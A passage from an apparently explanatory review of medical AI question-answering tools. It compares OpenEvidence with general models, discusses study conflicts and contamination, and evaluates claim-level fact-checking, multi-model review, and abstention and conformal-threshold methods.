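Neither study isolates the effect of a curated source, because the general models could search the web in both. A general model might have found the same guideline OpenEvidence had in its collection. The products also differ in their underlying models, hidden instructions and layout, any of which could have affected the ratings. A cleaner test would use one model and change only what it can search, as Masanneck and colleagues did with Perplexity and two neurology websites.

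In the NYU study, two finished products did worse than three others on one set of queries. This is therefore not evidence that curated retrieval fails, although the Yale experiments described earlier show how it can. Feng and colleagues similarly attribute OpenEvidence's lead broadly to engineering and customisation for its users, not to its collection of literature alone.

Citations are one of the main reasons for doctors to use these tools, but the NYU team did not rate the citations, which it acknowledged after a referee pointed it out. In Feng's study, physicians who saw citations favoured OpenEvidence even more strongly.

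| OpenEvidence's win difference | Without citations | With citations |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | +35.7 |
| Source quality | +38.8 | +59.3 |
| Verifiability | +26.2 | +59.7 |

The scores without citations are hard to interpret for the last two measures, because physicians who saw no citations could judge the sources only from what the text mentioned. Showing the citations solves this problem but weakens the blinding, because raters may recognise OpenEvidence's citation style, especially the many who already used the tool.

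The physicians also rated how authoritative the sources seemed and how easy the answers would be to check. They were not asked to confirm that each source supported the statement citing it, as SourceCheckup does, so a wrong statement with a link to a respected journal could score well on both measures.

### Contaminated tests and hidden questions

OpenEvidence, which investors valued at $12 billion, publicly attacked the NYU study and asked *Nature Medicine* to retract it. Its main scientific objection was contamination, which occurs when a model has seen the test questions and answers during training. MedQA and HealthBench are both public, and in *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski quotes the company as saying that other language models had seen common test questions and their answers.

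This is a reasonable objection to the first two tests. The referees had already raised it, and the NYU team conceded that it could not rule out contamination. The team answered that nobody had published the hospital queries, so no model could have memorised them, and the general models still led. That is a good reply about contamination, but queries sent to a GPT system may still suit GPT and its competitors.

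OpenEvidence has also publicized its own exam scores. In 2025 it announced a perfect score on the US medical licensing exam. In September 2026, about six weeks after Nadler publicly ruled out multiple-choice tests for outside researchers, the company announced that its Darwin model was the first to score 100% on MedQA (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*). If contamination makes other companies' MedQA scores unreliable, Darwin's score should be checked for it too, because it comes from the same public questions.

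The company also objected that HealthBench rewards arbitrary matters of style. In its example, OpenEvidence scored 20% worse for leaving out a particular email header. OpenAI created HealthBench, and its own model scored highest on it. The NYU team acknowledged that this overlap might have helped GPT-5.2 and described the HealthBench results as supplementary.

Wolters Kluwer criticised the hospital queries, calling the sample limited and impossible to reproduce. The NYU team published its rating scale and some sample questions but not the full set. Keeping questions private prevents developers from training on them, but other researchers can't check whether the selection was fair. Feng and colleagues released all their questions, answers and ratings, so other specialists can rate the same answers again, although future models may have been trained on the material.

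### Conflicts of interest

OpenEvidence also accused the NYU researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said they had asked to use its API to power a medical AI system that NYU was building, and that the paper appeared after the company declined. Oermann told Spichak that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its relevant interests in line with journal and hospital policies. He declined to comment further, without confirming or denying the request.

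NYU has an interest in the subject because it runs its own version of GPT, and the paper suggests that hospitals develop models based on their own data and use them alongside general ones. This interest could have influenced which queries the researchers chose. It is less likely to have influenced the ratings, because the physicians didn't know which system had written each answer and all 12 ranked the two groups in the same order.

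OpenEvidence was much more directly involved in the second study. It approached Feng's team three days after the NYU paper appeared, supplied the questions, helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians. The first survey emails went out on 16 June, about a day after it approached the team. None of the authors is affiliated with the company, and Feng did a pre-planned analysis without knowing which system was which. Anupam Jena, a co-author, was also the corresponding author of the study of OpenEvidence's users, which he wrote with three OpenEvidence employees.

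OpenEvidence emailed its survey to 12,000 physicians, of whom 214 responded and only 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation. This low rate matters if participants had different preferences from those who didn't take part. Physicians who like OpenEvidence may have been more willing to help with its survey, and could have guessed that its product was among the four.

Feng and colleagues partly addressed this by recruiting physicians with and without OpenEvidence accounts. Of those who finished, 78 had an account and 71 had never had one. OpenEvidence's win difference on accuracy, combining results with and without citations, was 33.8 among account holders and 22.6 among the others. Familiarity therefore seems to have increased OpenEvidence's lead but not created it. The comparison can't rule out other differences between the 1.2% and everyone else, such as an interest in AI or a preference for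 detailed answers.

The NYU team did not report a comparable figure for how it recruited its 12 physicians. According to Feng and colleagues, these physicians all came from one institution and were not known to be matched to the topics they rated, so a cardiologist may have rated an answer about skin disease. They were, however, independent of OpenEvidence. Feng's study had more raters, and they were better qualified for each question, but the company under test recruited them.

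### Model judges and specialists

Feng's team also had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 repeat the physicians' task on the same pairs of answers, again without the systems' names. The model judges generally agreed with the specialists about which system was best, but they ranked the others differently.

The team measured this with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings one pair at a time. Four systems form six pairs, so

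tau = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in the opposite order) ÷ 6

Suppose the specialists rank four systems A, B, C, D, and a model judge ranks them A, D, C, B. The two rankings agree on the three pairs that include A and disagree on the other three, so tau is 0. Tau would be 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

| Judge | Average tau with the specialists |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 |
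| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 |
| All three combined | −0.067 |

GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy and clinical utility, although it was not told which ones it had written. The specialists had placed those answers last on every measure. A model may rate answers higher when they are organised and worded like its own. All three judges also gave more extreme scores than the physicians.

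Combining the judges did not eliminate self-preference, which casts doubt on the NYU team's HealthBench scores. That team had replaced a single GPT judge with a panel of models from the same three developers to reduce bias. GPT-5.2 came first on HealthBench with the model panel but second with NYU's physicians. However, the NYU panel applied written criteria, while Feng's judges had none. Criteria leave less room for self-preference, so the NYU panel may have been more reliable than Feng's.

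With only four systems ranked, swapping two adjacent ones changes tau by 0.33, and Feng's team ran the judges with minimal reasoning, so the exact values could easily change with other models or settings. Even so, developers who use a model to compare versions of a medical chatbot have good reason to check its preferences against those of specialists first, particularly if the judge and the chatbot are built on the same model.

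In July 2026, OpenEvidence launched EvidenceGrade, which uses a language model to give each of the product's answers a letter grade based on factors such as the design of the cited studies and the strength of their results. Grading an answer this way is a narrower task than choosing the better of two answers, and Feng's results don't show how well a model does it. Until someone compares the grades with specialists' judgements, a doctor can't know how much information an A grade adds to the citations.

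### A later comparison of potential harm

The most useful comparison since then is the 2026 revision of NOHARM, the test of severe errors described earlier. The NOHARM team had asked the medical AI companies for API access, and several agreed after it published sample cases, its grading method and its code. The revision came out on 13 July and included four RAG tools, from OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health, but not UpToDate Expert AI.

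Palmer reports that the four tools' advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the general models. The differences among the four were not statistically significant, but Doximity advertised that it had outranked OpenEvidence.

This result supports the medical tools on harm, which neither June study could assess because Feng's team did not measure it and NYU's raters flagged too little of it. The cases also came from doctors' requests for specialist advice, not from users of OpenEvidence or a hospital's GPT. But most severe errors in NOHARM were omissions, and NYU's raters had often criticised OpenEvidence for leaving out safety information. OpenEvidence may have improved between February and July, or it may handle full case descriptions better than brief queries.

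The NOHARM team also ran a trial in which doctors used GPT-5.4, conventional resources or a tool of their choice. Doctors with AI did better on the safety test, but gained less than they could have because they often ignored good advice. Those who could choose any tool picked OpenEvidence most often.

OpenEvidence released three new models for clinicians in September 2026, after all of these tests. The scores from February, June and July therefore come from earlier versions of the product.

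## Checking each claim against clinical guidelines and rewriting errors

Because a model can misread or ignore the passages that RAG supplies, some developers also check its answer. Software splits the answer into claims and looks up guideline text for each one, and a language model judges whether the text supports the claim. A model then rewrites any unsupported claims, and the software checks the new version. In tests on cancer and heart guidelines, this process fixed many errors, but it missed others and turned some correct claims into wrong ones.

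### The oncology study

Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, describe a system of this kind that they first presented in 2025. It works in five steps:

1. GPT-4o answers the question using ordinary RAG over guidelines on prostate and breast cancer.
2. It splits the answer into claims, typically about seven.
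3. The software retrieves seven guideline passages for each claim, and GPT-4o labels the claim true or false.
4. GPT-4o rewrites the false claims, and the software checks them again, for up to three rounds.
5. GPT-4o puts the corrected claims back into the answer.

The system searches again in step 3 because the passages that best match a question may not cover everything in the answer. When the team reused the original passages instead, the checker caught fewer errors and raised more false alarms.

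People with medical training compared the answers before and after checking on four sets of questions.

| Questions | Number | Wrong claims caught | Flags that were right | Answers improved | Answers worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, used to tune the prompts | 50 | 78% | 66% | 20% | 8% |
| Prostate and breast cancer | 60 | 47% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Real cases from a tumour board | 40 | 46% | 85% | 50% | 7.5% |
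| Neurology | 65 | 52% | 86% | 7.7% | 3% |

The 78% comes from the questions the team used to tune its prompts, so the other rows are a better guide. In those rows, the checker caught about half of the wrong claims.

Checking helped most on cases from a tumour board, a meeting where specialists agree on a patient's treatment. These cases are complex and no single guideline passage answers them, so the first drafts had more to fix. But one researcher rated this set under a senior colleague's supervision, whereas four doctors rated the second set without knowing one another's scores. The 2025 preprint reported lower figures for the tumour board, with 40% of answers improved and 6% worsened, and listed 80 cases rather than 40.

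The published abstract also reports a hallucination detection rate of up to 80%, which MedGemma, another model, reached on the tuning questions. GPT-4o's rate ranged from 0% to 50%, but hallucinations made up at most 2% of its claims in any set, so each of these rates is based on a handful of cases.

Self-refinement, a simpler method in which a model criticises its own answer and then revises it, sometimes did better than claim-checking. On AMEGA, a test of how well answers follow guidelines, self-refinement raised GPT-4o's score by 2.9 points and claim-checking by 1.1. But for Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, claim-checking added 4.4 points and self-refinement only 0.8. The two methods did not differ significantly for three recent Gemini models. Claim-checking used about ten times as many tokens as writing the first answer.

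Checking each claim also lets readers see which guideline passage supports it. In *Atomic fact-checking increases clinician trust*, a randomised trial with 356 clinicians, Adams, Marx and colleagues (2026) found that presenting treatment advice this way raised the share who expressed trust in it from 26.9% to 66.5%. This increase in trust is justified only if the checker is usually right.

### An audit of 606 flagged claims

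In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) examined every claim that their checker flagged. They wrote 160 questions on four European Society of Cardiology guidelines published between 2021 and 2025. One hundred questions described a patient from published case reports, and 60 asked for facts such as a threshold.

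GPT-5.4 wrote each answer from its training alone, in six or seven sentences and without hedging, so that its natural errors would show. GPT-4.1-mini, a much cheaper model, split the answer into claims, compared each one with five guideline passages, and labeled it supported, refuted or unverifiable. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the refuted claims, for up to three rounds.

The team compared four retrieval set-ups. The first stored each guideline table whole, and the second stored every recommendation separately. The third and fourth also stored recommendations separately, but the third searched only the relevant guideline and the fourth searched only the relevant section of it. The team ran each set-up three times on all 160 questions, which produced 1,920 final answers.

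| Retrieval set-up | Claims flagged | True errors among them | Known errors caught over three runs (of 59) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tables | 141 | 63 (44.7%) | 42 |
| Separate recommendations | 154 | 72 (46.8%) | 42 |
| Separate, relevant guideline only | 157 | 71 (45.2%) | 43 |
| Separate, relevant section only | 154 | 78 (50.6%) | 47 |

Restricting the search to one section worked best, but the team knew which section to search because it had written the questions from the guidelines. A hospital's software would have to identify the right section from the doctor's question.

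Of the 606 flagged claims, 284 were true errors, 235 were correct claims that the checker had misjudged, 50 had support from other sources but not from the guidelines, and 37 matched a different version of a guideline. Because all four set-ups checked the same drafts, the 606 included many repeats. There were 160 distinct claims, of which 59 (37%) were true errors.

These figures may understate the checker's accuracy. A doctor would want to know that a claim is based on an outdated guideline, and counting all 37 version mismatches as errors would raise the share of correct flags from 47% to 53%. The clinician on the team also confirmed only the flags labeled as true errors, not the 235 labeled as checker mistakes. When GPT-5.4 later judged the same claims, it also rejected 113 of those 235. If all 113 claims were wrong, about 66% of the flags would have been correct.

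### Errors that the checker missed

A single run caught between 35.6% and 41.2% of the 59 known errors, depending on the retrieval set-up. Three runs together caught 71% to 80%. For each set-up, only about 12% of the errors it caught were found in all three runs.

Some of this inconsistency probably comes from the writing rather than the checking. GPT-5.4 seems to have written a new draft for each run, so an error flagged in one run may have been absent from the others. If so, combining three runs is less useful than it looks, because it finds errors in three different answers, not more errors in one.

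On the other hand, the 59 known errors include only those that at least one set-up flagged, so the checker could have caught a smaller share of all errors than of these 59.

| Type of error | Distinct claims |
|---|---|
| Wrong number, such as a threshold or dose | 25 |
| Wrong strength or direction of advice, such as "is recommended" for "should be considered" | 14 |
| Wrong class of recommendation or level of evidence | 8 |
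| Wrong group of patients | 6 |
| Guideline cited for something it does not contain | 6 |

Most of these errors were close to the truth, which makes them hard to spot. In a separate review of claims that the checker had accepted, the clinician found two answers that put the threshold for an atrial high-rate episode at 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170. These episodes are bursts of fast beats in the heart's upper chambers that a pacemaker can record. A difference of five beats per minute may rarely matter to a patient, but an equally small error could matter in a drug dose or a cut-off for surgery.

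To catch such an error, the checker has to find the right passage, make sure it applies to the same patients, and notice that one number differs. Masimov and colleagues suggest adding a program that compares the numbers and the strength of the advice in each claim with those in the guideline. They estimate that this program would have caught four of the five errors the clinician found in this review.

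### Harm from corrections

The rewriting prompt lists each rejected claim with the checker's one-sentence reason, and tells GPT-5.4 to fix those problems and keep everything else. If the checker, which is a weaker model than GPT-5.4, rejects a claim by mistake, the prompt still tells GPT-5.4 to change it.

The process corrected 38 of the 59 distinct claims that were wrong. But it introduced errors into 15 of the 75 distinct claims that the checker had wrongly rejected, so it spoiled about two correct claims for every five wrong ones it fixed. It also weakened 17 correct claims until the checker stopped rejecting them, which is safer but makes the advice less useful.

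After the last round, the checker still rejected 76 claims in the final answers, but 27 of these were correct. Of the 49 wrong claims, 26 were original errors that the process had failed to fix, and corrections had introduced 17 (35%). Three others followed a different guideline version, and the remaining three were new errors.

The 17 include only harmful corrections that the checker still rejected. The count excludes any claim that rewriting made wrong but the checker accepted, so the true number could be higher.

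### How many final answers contained an error

The 49 wrong claims appeared in 32 of the 1,920 final answers, which gives the study's headline rate of 1.7%. The rate excludes every wrong claim that the checker accepted.

To estimate how many accepted claims were wrong, the clinician reviewed 100 of them without seeing the models' verdicts and found five errors. The sample deliberately included all 11 claims that a second model had disputed. After adjusting for this, the team estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%).

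A small error rate per claim adds up over a whole answer:

accepted claims per answer = 14,274 ÷ 1,920 ≈ 7.4

wrong accepted claims per answer = 7.4 × 0.032 ≈ 0.24

share of answers with at least one = 1 − (1 − 0.032)^7.4 ≈ 21%

With the ends of the confidence interval, the share ranges from 5% to 40%. Even the lowest figure is three times the headline rate.

This calculation assumes that the final answers had as many accepted claims, and the same error rate, as the sampled first drafts. It also assumes that errors occur independently. If wrong claims always came in pairs, about 12% of answers would contain them. The sample excluded claims the checker had called unverifiable, although these also stayed in the answers. All five errors were small deviations from the guideline, such as a slightly wrong blood pressure target, so even if 21% of answers contained an error, that would not mean a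 fifth of them were dangerous.

After checking, the number of hallucinated claims fell almost sixfold, from 284 to 49. Masimov and colleagues also report that checking reduced hallucinated content by "roughly an order of magnitude", from 284 to 32, but this compares 284 claims with 32 answers.

That comparison counts only errors the checker detected. The team's 3.2% estimate implies about 452 more wrong claims among those accepted. If these stayed in the answers unchanged, the total number of wrong claims fell from about 736 to 501, or by roughly a third. The confidence interval is consistent with a reduction of 19% to 62%.

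The study also does not show whether checking afterwards works better than supplying the guideline at the start. The team did not give GPT-5.4 the guidelines before it wrote its answers, and did not test an ordinary RAG system on the same questions.

### Ways to improve the checker

Current evidence suggests that people are much better than models at recognising false medical claims. In *MedFact* (2025), a Chinese dataset of claims from model-written answers, people had an F1 score of 84 on claims that the evidence refuted, while GPT-4o scored 45. No other model reached 52 without special training. GPT-4o scored 83 on claims that the evidence supported, so a checker can have high overall accuracy and still do badly on false claims, which matter most. These models are old, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

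A stronger second judge helps somewhat. When Masimov's team gave GPT-5.4 the same claims and passages, it confirmed 234 of the 284 true errors that the first checker had found. If a system rewrote a claim only when both models rejected it, 61% of its flags on these data would have been correct, up from 47%, but it would have missed the other 50 errors. GPT-5.4 had also written the answers, so it may have missed some of its own mistakes.

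Each run of the check costs less than two cents per answer, but repeating it produces more false alarms as well as finding more errors. A voting rule could remove some of the false alarms. Among claims flagged under at least three of the four retrieval set-ups, 51% were true errors, compared with 26% of those flagged under only one. The rule would still have missed about a third of the known errors.

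Human reviewers could concentrate on claims the models disagree about, which would take little time but catch only about a third of the errors. In a sample of accepted claims, three of the 11 that GPT-5.4 disputed were wrong (27%), compared with two of the 89 others (2%). The sample included every disputed claim but only some of the rest. In the full set of 300 claims, the same rates imply three wrong claims among the 11 disputed ones and six or seven among the other 289. The team's suggestion that a second model could intercept most of the remaining errors therefore overstates the benefit.

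A person could also review each flag before the model rewrites anything, which would prevent most of the harm from unnecessary corrections. The checker flagged about one claim for every three answers, a manageable number for staff preparing a leaflet or a stored reply. Human review would be less practical for a public chatbot, whose users expect an answer within seconds.

### CHECK: a database and a trained classifier

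*Trustworthy AI for Medicine* (Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues, 2025) describes CHECK, in which a model judge compares an answer with a database of clinical trials. In addition to this lookup, a separate classifier uses the probabilities that five language models assign to the answer's wording to estimate whether it is a hallucination.

The classifier relies on the idea that models tend to agree on facts and differ on inventions. It uses two main measures. Entropy is high when a model is unsure which token comes next:

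H = −Σ p log p

Suppose the next token is a dose that could be either 20 or 40. If a model assigns them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.33 (using natural logarithms). If it assigns 0.5 to each, the entropy rises to 0.69.

Kullback–Leibler divergence is high when two models, P and Q, give different probabilities:

D = Σ P log (P ÷ Q)

If one model gives 20 a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, both are confident and have low entropy, but the divergence between them is 1.76, compared with 0 if they agreed exactly. This measure can therefore detect a confident error by one model, but not a falsehood that all five learned from the same web pages, which is why CHECK also needs the database.

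| Database check | Classifier | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | CHECK accepts the answer |
| False | False | CHECK marks it as a hallucination |
| False | True | A person reviews it for a false fact the models may share |
| True | False | A person reviews it for a possible error in reasoning |
| Not covered | Either | The classifier gives a provisional verdict and a person confirms it |

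This is more cautious than the cardiology system, because disagreement leads to human review instead of an automatic rewrite.

The abstract reports that CHECK cut the hallucination rate of Llama-3.3-70B from 31% to 0.3%, but the experiment behind this figure instead tested how the information given to Llama affected its answers. The team asked Llama 15 questions about each of 100 clinical trials and varied the information it received.

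| Information given to Llama | Hallucinations | Supported answers | Not covered by the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title of the trial | 31% | 38% | 29% |
| Full registry record | 3.6% | 78% | 16% |
| Prepared summary of the record | 0.3% | 97% | 2% |

The drop shows the benefit of retrieving the right document rather than of checking the answer. Just giving Llama the registry record brought the rate down to 3.6%. The 0.3% is also probably too low, because Llama had helped prepare the summaries, answered from them, and then judged its own answers against a database of the same summaries, so an error in a summary could pass through all three steps.

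The classifier's own results are more modest. In a test set of 454 answers, 82 were hallucinations. The classifier caught about 54 of these and missed about 28 (recall 0.66), and it wrongly flagged about 14 factual answers (precision 0.79). Its accuracy was 91%, compared with the 82% that would come from labeling every answer factual.

Its AUC was 0.95. This is the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen hallucination as more suspicious than a randomly chosen factual answer, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For single claims, the AUC was 0.90 on clinical trials and 0.76 on a set of disease descriptions that included deliberately falsified versions. Splitting answers into claims therefore made errors harder to detect, although it allows a system to correct them individually.

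The training data may also have made the task too easy. The factual examples came mostly from answers based on summaries, and the hallucinations mostly from answers based on a title alone. The classifier could have learned partly to recognise answers that a model wrote without a source.

The scores from CHECK's classifier seem useful for deciding which answers to recheck. On the MedQA exam, the team selected the 40% of questions with the most suspicious answers, had GPT-4o answer each one 12 more times, and took the most common choice. Accuracy rose from 90.9% to 92.1%. *Learning the Phenotype of Medical Hallucinations*, a later preprint on CHECK, extends the classifier to newer models, including GPT-5, with AUCs of 0.95 to 0.98. It also repeats the claim that CHECK reduced the hallucination rate from 31% to 0.3%.

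### Several models reviewing one another

Some developers have several models discuss an answer instead of comparing it with a guideline. The hope is that one will notice another's mistake. Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, tested three versions of this design in October 2026:

- In a panel, three copies of a model answer as different specialists, and a fourth keeps only the conclusions that at least two of them support.
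- In a debate, three copies read and respond to one another for two rounds before another writes the final answer.
- In a hierarchy, three copies propose answers, three more improve them, and a seventh combines the results.

The team tested each design with four models and compared the results with those of the same model working alone. There were three tasks, an exam and two that used hospital records. Another model, Gemma 4, split the explanations into claims and judged each one.

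Collaboration improved the task score in 23 of 36 comparisons but rarely reduced hallucination. Hallucination clearly fell in four comparisons, all with GPT-5.4-mini, and clearly rose in eight, spread across the other three models. In the remaining 24, the change was too small to distinguish from chance. On the exam, GPT-5.4-mini's share of hallucinated claims fell from 15.3% to 13.1% when it worked as a panel. Llama-3.2-3B's share rose from 29.7% to 35.1% in a debate. Increasing the number of copies from three to seven made almost no difference.

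One likely reason is that copies of a model share the same training and so tend to make the same mistakes, which makes their agreement weak evidence that a claim is true. CHECK partly avoids this problem by comparing different models.

Using a better model, GPT-5.4-mini, for the final step of combining answers from six copies of Llama cut the share of claims that contradicted medical references from 14.8% to 4.4%. But GPT-5.4-mini working alone had a rate of 4.2%, so the six copies of Llama added nothing useful on this measure.

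Jang and colleagues also tested the correction step by itself and found that its benefit depended on which model did the rewriting. They showed each model the claims that Gemma had flagged in that model's explanation and asked it to answer again. GPT-5.4-mini then contradicted medical references 53% less often, and Qwen3-32B did so 19% less often. Llama did not improve measurably on any type of error, and its rewrites introduced new internal contradictions at about twice the rate of the other models.

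These models were small or mid-sized, ran with their reasoning modes switched off, and could not search for evidence, so stronger systems might gain more from working together. The reported gains from correction may also be overstated. Gemma both flagged the errors and graded the new answers, and its judgements agreed only moderately with those of two human reviewers (kappas of 0.44 to 0.55). As in the cardiology study, some rewritten claims may have passed the check without becoming true.

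## Declining to answer when the evidence is weak

A checker that rewrites doubtful claims can turn correct ones into errors, as the cardiology study showed. A system can avoid this by leaving doubtful claims out, though this means giving a shorter answer or none. It scores each answer or claim by how well supported it seems and withholds those below a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, but it lowers the error rate only if correct claims tend to score higher than incorrect ones.

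### The error–coverage curve

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a paper on scientific reasoning, calculates coverage (the share of questions answered) and the error rate among those answers at each score threshold, which gives a curve of error against coverage. Raising the threshold would remove all the wrong answers before any correct ones if the scores were perfect, but would leave the error rate about the same if they were useless.

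*From Attribution to Abstention* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) plots this curve for summaries of radiology reports and doctor-patient conversations. Its score uses attention, the internal weights that control how much each earlier token influences the next one. A summary sentence scores high if the model concentrated its attention on particular source sentences while writing it, and low if the model spread its attention thinly.

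The table shows the results for HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a small model with extra medical training. A sentence counted as faithful if the source document fully supported it. The last column is calculated from the 3,000 sentences the model wrote.

| Sentences kept | Faithful | Not faithful | Faithful sentences withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 61.7% | 38.3% | 0 |
| 80% | 72.6% | 27.4% | About 110 |
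| 60% | 76.8% | 23.2% | About 470 |
| 40% | 80.4% | 19.6% | About 890 |

The error rate fell steeply at first and then more slowly as the system withheld more sentences. Of the first 600 sentences withheld, about 490 were unfaithful, so the reader lost little of value. Of the next 600, only about 240 were unfaithful, so the system was now withholding more faithful sentences than unfaithful ones. Even after the system had withheld 60% of the text, almost a fifth of what remained was not fully supported.

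Faithfulness for Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model, started at 62.2% and rose to only 64–65% at moderate coverage. It fell below its starting point when the system kept less than a fifth of the sentences, so the highest-scoring sentences were less faithful than average. A stricter threshold can therefore make summaries less reliable as well as shorter.

Yan and colleagues attribute the difference to medical training, but they tested only one model of each kind, which is weak evidence for that. A simpler score, the similarity in meaning between a summary sentence and its closest source sentence, worked about as well as attention for HuatuoGPT and better for Qwen. Claude Opus 4.6 judged which sentences were faithful, and the team checked only 100 of its judgements by hand.

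Curves also make comparisons between systems fairer. Some developers train a model to abstain, which fixes the share of questions it answers, while others use an adjustable threshold. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) recommends adjusting the threshold until both systems answer the same share of questions before comparing their errors.

### Confidence, agreement and support

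The simplest signal is the model's confidence. A developer can ask the model to rate its confidence as a number, read the probabilities it assigned to its words, or give it the option to abstain.

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested abstention on medical exam questions in *Knowing When to Abstain*. They had GPT-4.1-mini remove key details from each question and added an option to abstain. Human reviewers checked a sample of these questions and thought abstaining was right for 78% of them. The model was right in 71% of the cases where it abstained (precision), but it abstained in only 13% of the cases where it should have (recall).

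Those percentages are consistent with a sample of 49 questions, in which abstaining was right for 38 and the model abstained on seven, five of them correctly. Machcha and colleagues conclude that the model rarely abstains unnecessarily. But abstaining on seven questions at random would have been right about 78% of the time, so these results don't suggest that the model chose better than chance, though seven abstentions are too few to be sure. The evidence of low recall is clearer, since the model answered 33 of the 38 questions it should have declined.

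A model's probabilities can be too low or too high. Shrestha and Kim (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, had GPT-4.1 extract facts from US drug labels and chest X-ray reports. On most label sections, it was right more often than its probabilities implied. On the X-ray reports, it gave near-certain probabilities to items that were wrong. A confidence threshold that works for one kind of document may be far too strict or too lenient for another.

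Another signal is agreement between repeated answers. In *Nature* in 2024, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues measured this with semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning before applying the entropy formula given earlier, so "from age 40" and "starting at forty" count as agreement despite their different wording. Suppose a model answers the question about mammograms ten times, and six answers give a starting age of 40 while four give 50. The semantic entropy is 0.67, which is high for two possible answers, and the system could decline. If all ten answers agreed, it would be 0.

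Semantic entropy would also be 0 if all ten answers gave the outdated age of 50. Asking the same question repeatedly reveals errors that vary between attempts, but a model that learned a false statement from many web pages will repeat it every time. Farquhar's team aimed the method at arbitrary errors and did not expect it to catch these consistent ones.

Checking an answer against retrieved text can catch some errors that a model makes consistently, because the text comes from outside the model. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, compared two ways of scoring claims in biographies. Small models trained to judge whether one text supports another matched or outperformed larger language models asked for a confidence score, with less than a hundredth of the computation. But the team always supplied a suitable reference text, and a real search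 may not find one. If the search returns the Task Force's 2016 recommendation, an answer that repeats its outdated age will get a high support score.

### An instruction combined with a gate

*Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) combines an instruction to abstain when evidence is insufficient with a separate gate that can block the answer. The gate uses three scores from 0 to 1: agreement among three answers, stability when the question is reworded, and the share of the answer's main words that appear in the source text.

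support deficit = 1 − (agreement + stability + word overlap) ÷ 3

The gate blocks any answer with a deficit above 0.55, so the three scores must add up to at least 1.35 for an answer to pass.

The test had 50 handwritten factual questions, ten of each of five types. Only one type was answerable. In the other four types, the source lacked the answer, gave two conflicting answers, or covered a related subject, or the prompt pressed the model to answer without evidence. The table shows how often each model hallucinated, which here mostly means answering when it should have declined.

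| Safeguard | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Instruction | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Gate | 20% | 18% | 24% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 4% |

With the gate alone, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each answered seven of the ten questions with conflicting sources. They consistently picked one side, so their answers were stable and shared words with the source. Scores as low as 0.67, 0.46 and 0.26 were enough to pass, since they add up to 1.39.

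Hintsanen concludes that near-zero hallucination required both safeguards. The table doesn't support this for the two GPT-4o models, which did equally well with the instruction alone. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, adding the gate prevented one hallucination in 50 questions.

The mix of questions also favors programs that decline often. A program that declined all 50 would have been right on 40, matching the 80% accuracy that GPT-4o mini achieved with the gate alone. Only ten questions were answerable, so the 10% false refusal rate for both GPT-4o models represents one question each.

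A second test asked 100 questions with no source text, all of which the models were supposed to decline. GPT-3.5 Turbo followed the instruction only 62 times, but the gate blocked all 100 answers. A gate may therefore be a useful backup for a model that follows instructions poorly. This test was easy for the gate, though, because the word-overlap score is always zero without a source, and the test included no answerable questions that the gate could block by mistake. None of the questions were chosen to test medicine, all three models are old, and the full system needs about 22 model calls per question.

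### Setting the threshold from labelled examples

Hintsanen's threshold of 0.55 comes with no promise about the error rate. Conformal methods set the threshold from labelled examples so that the error rate has a known limit. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied them to the claims in a model's answers:

1. Collect n questions like those the system will receive, have the model answer them, and label every claim true or false.
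2. For each answer, find the safe threshold, the lowest one at which every remaining claim is true.
3. Sort these n safe thresholds from smallest to largest and take the one in position k.
4. Use it for new questions, removing every claim that scores below it.

The position depends on the target error rate, α:

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

Suppose an answer has claims scoring 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and only the one scoring 0.7 is false. The safe threshold, just above 0.7, removes the false claim but also the true one that scored 0.4.

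With 99 examples and a target of 10%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the system uses the 90th smallest safe threshold. If a new question comes from the same pool as the examples, its safe threshold is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100. There is therefore a 90% chance that it is no higher than the chosen threshold, in which case the system removes every false claim. This holds even if the scores are poor, but poor scores lead to a higher threshold, so the system removes more true claims.

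The method guarantees that at least 90% of filtered answers will contain no false claim, on average over similar questions and over the possible sets of examples used to choose the threshold. The rate for any one set can be lower. With 99 examples, the true rate has a standard deviation of about three percentage points around 90%. Mohri and Hashimoto chose thresholds from only 25 examples at a time, and their results varied between sets by about nine points.

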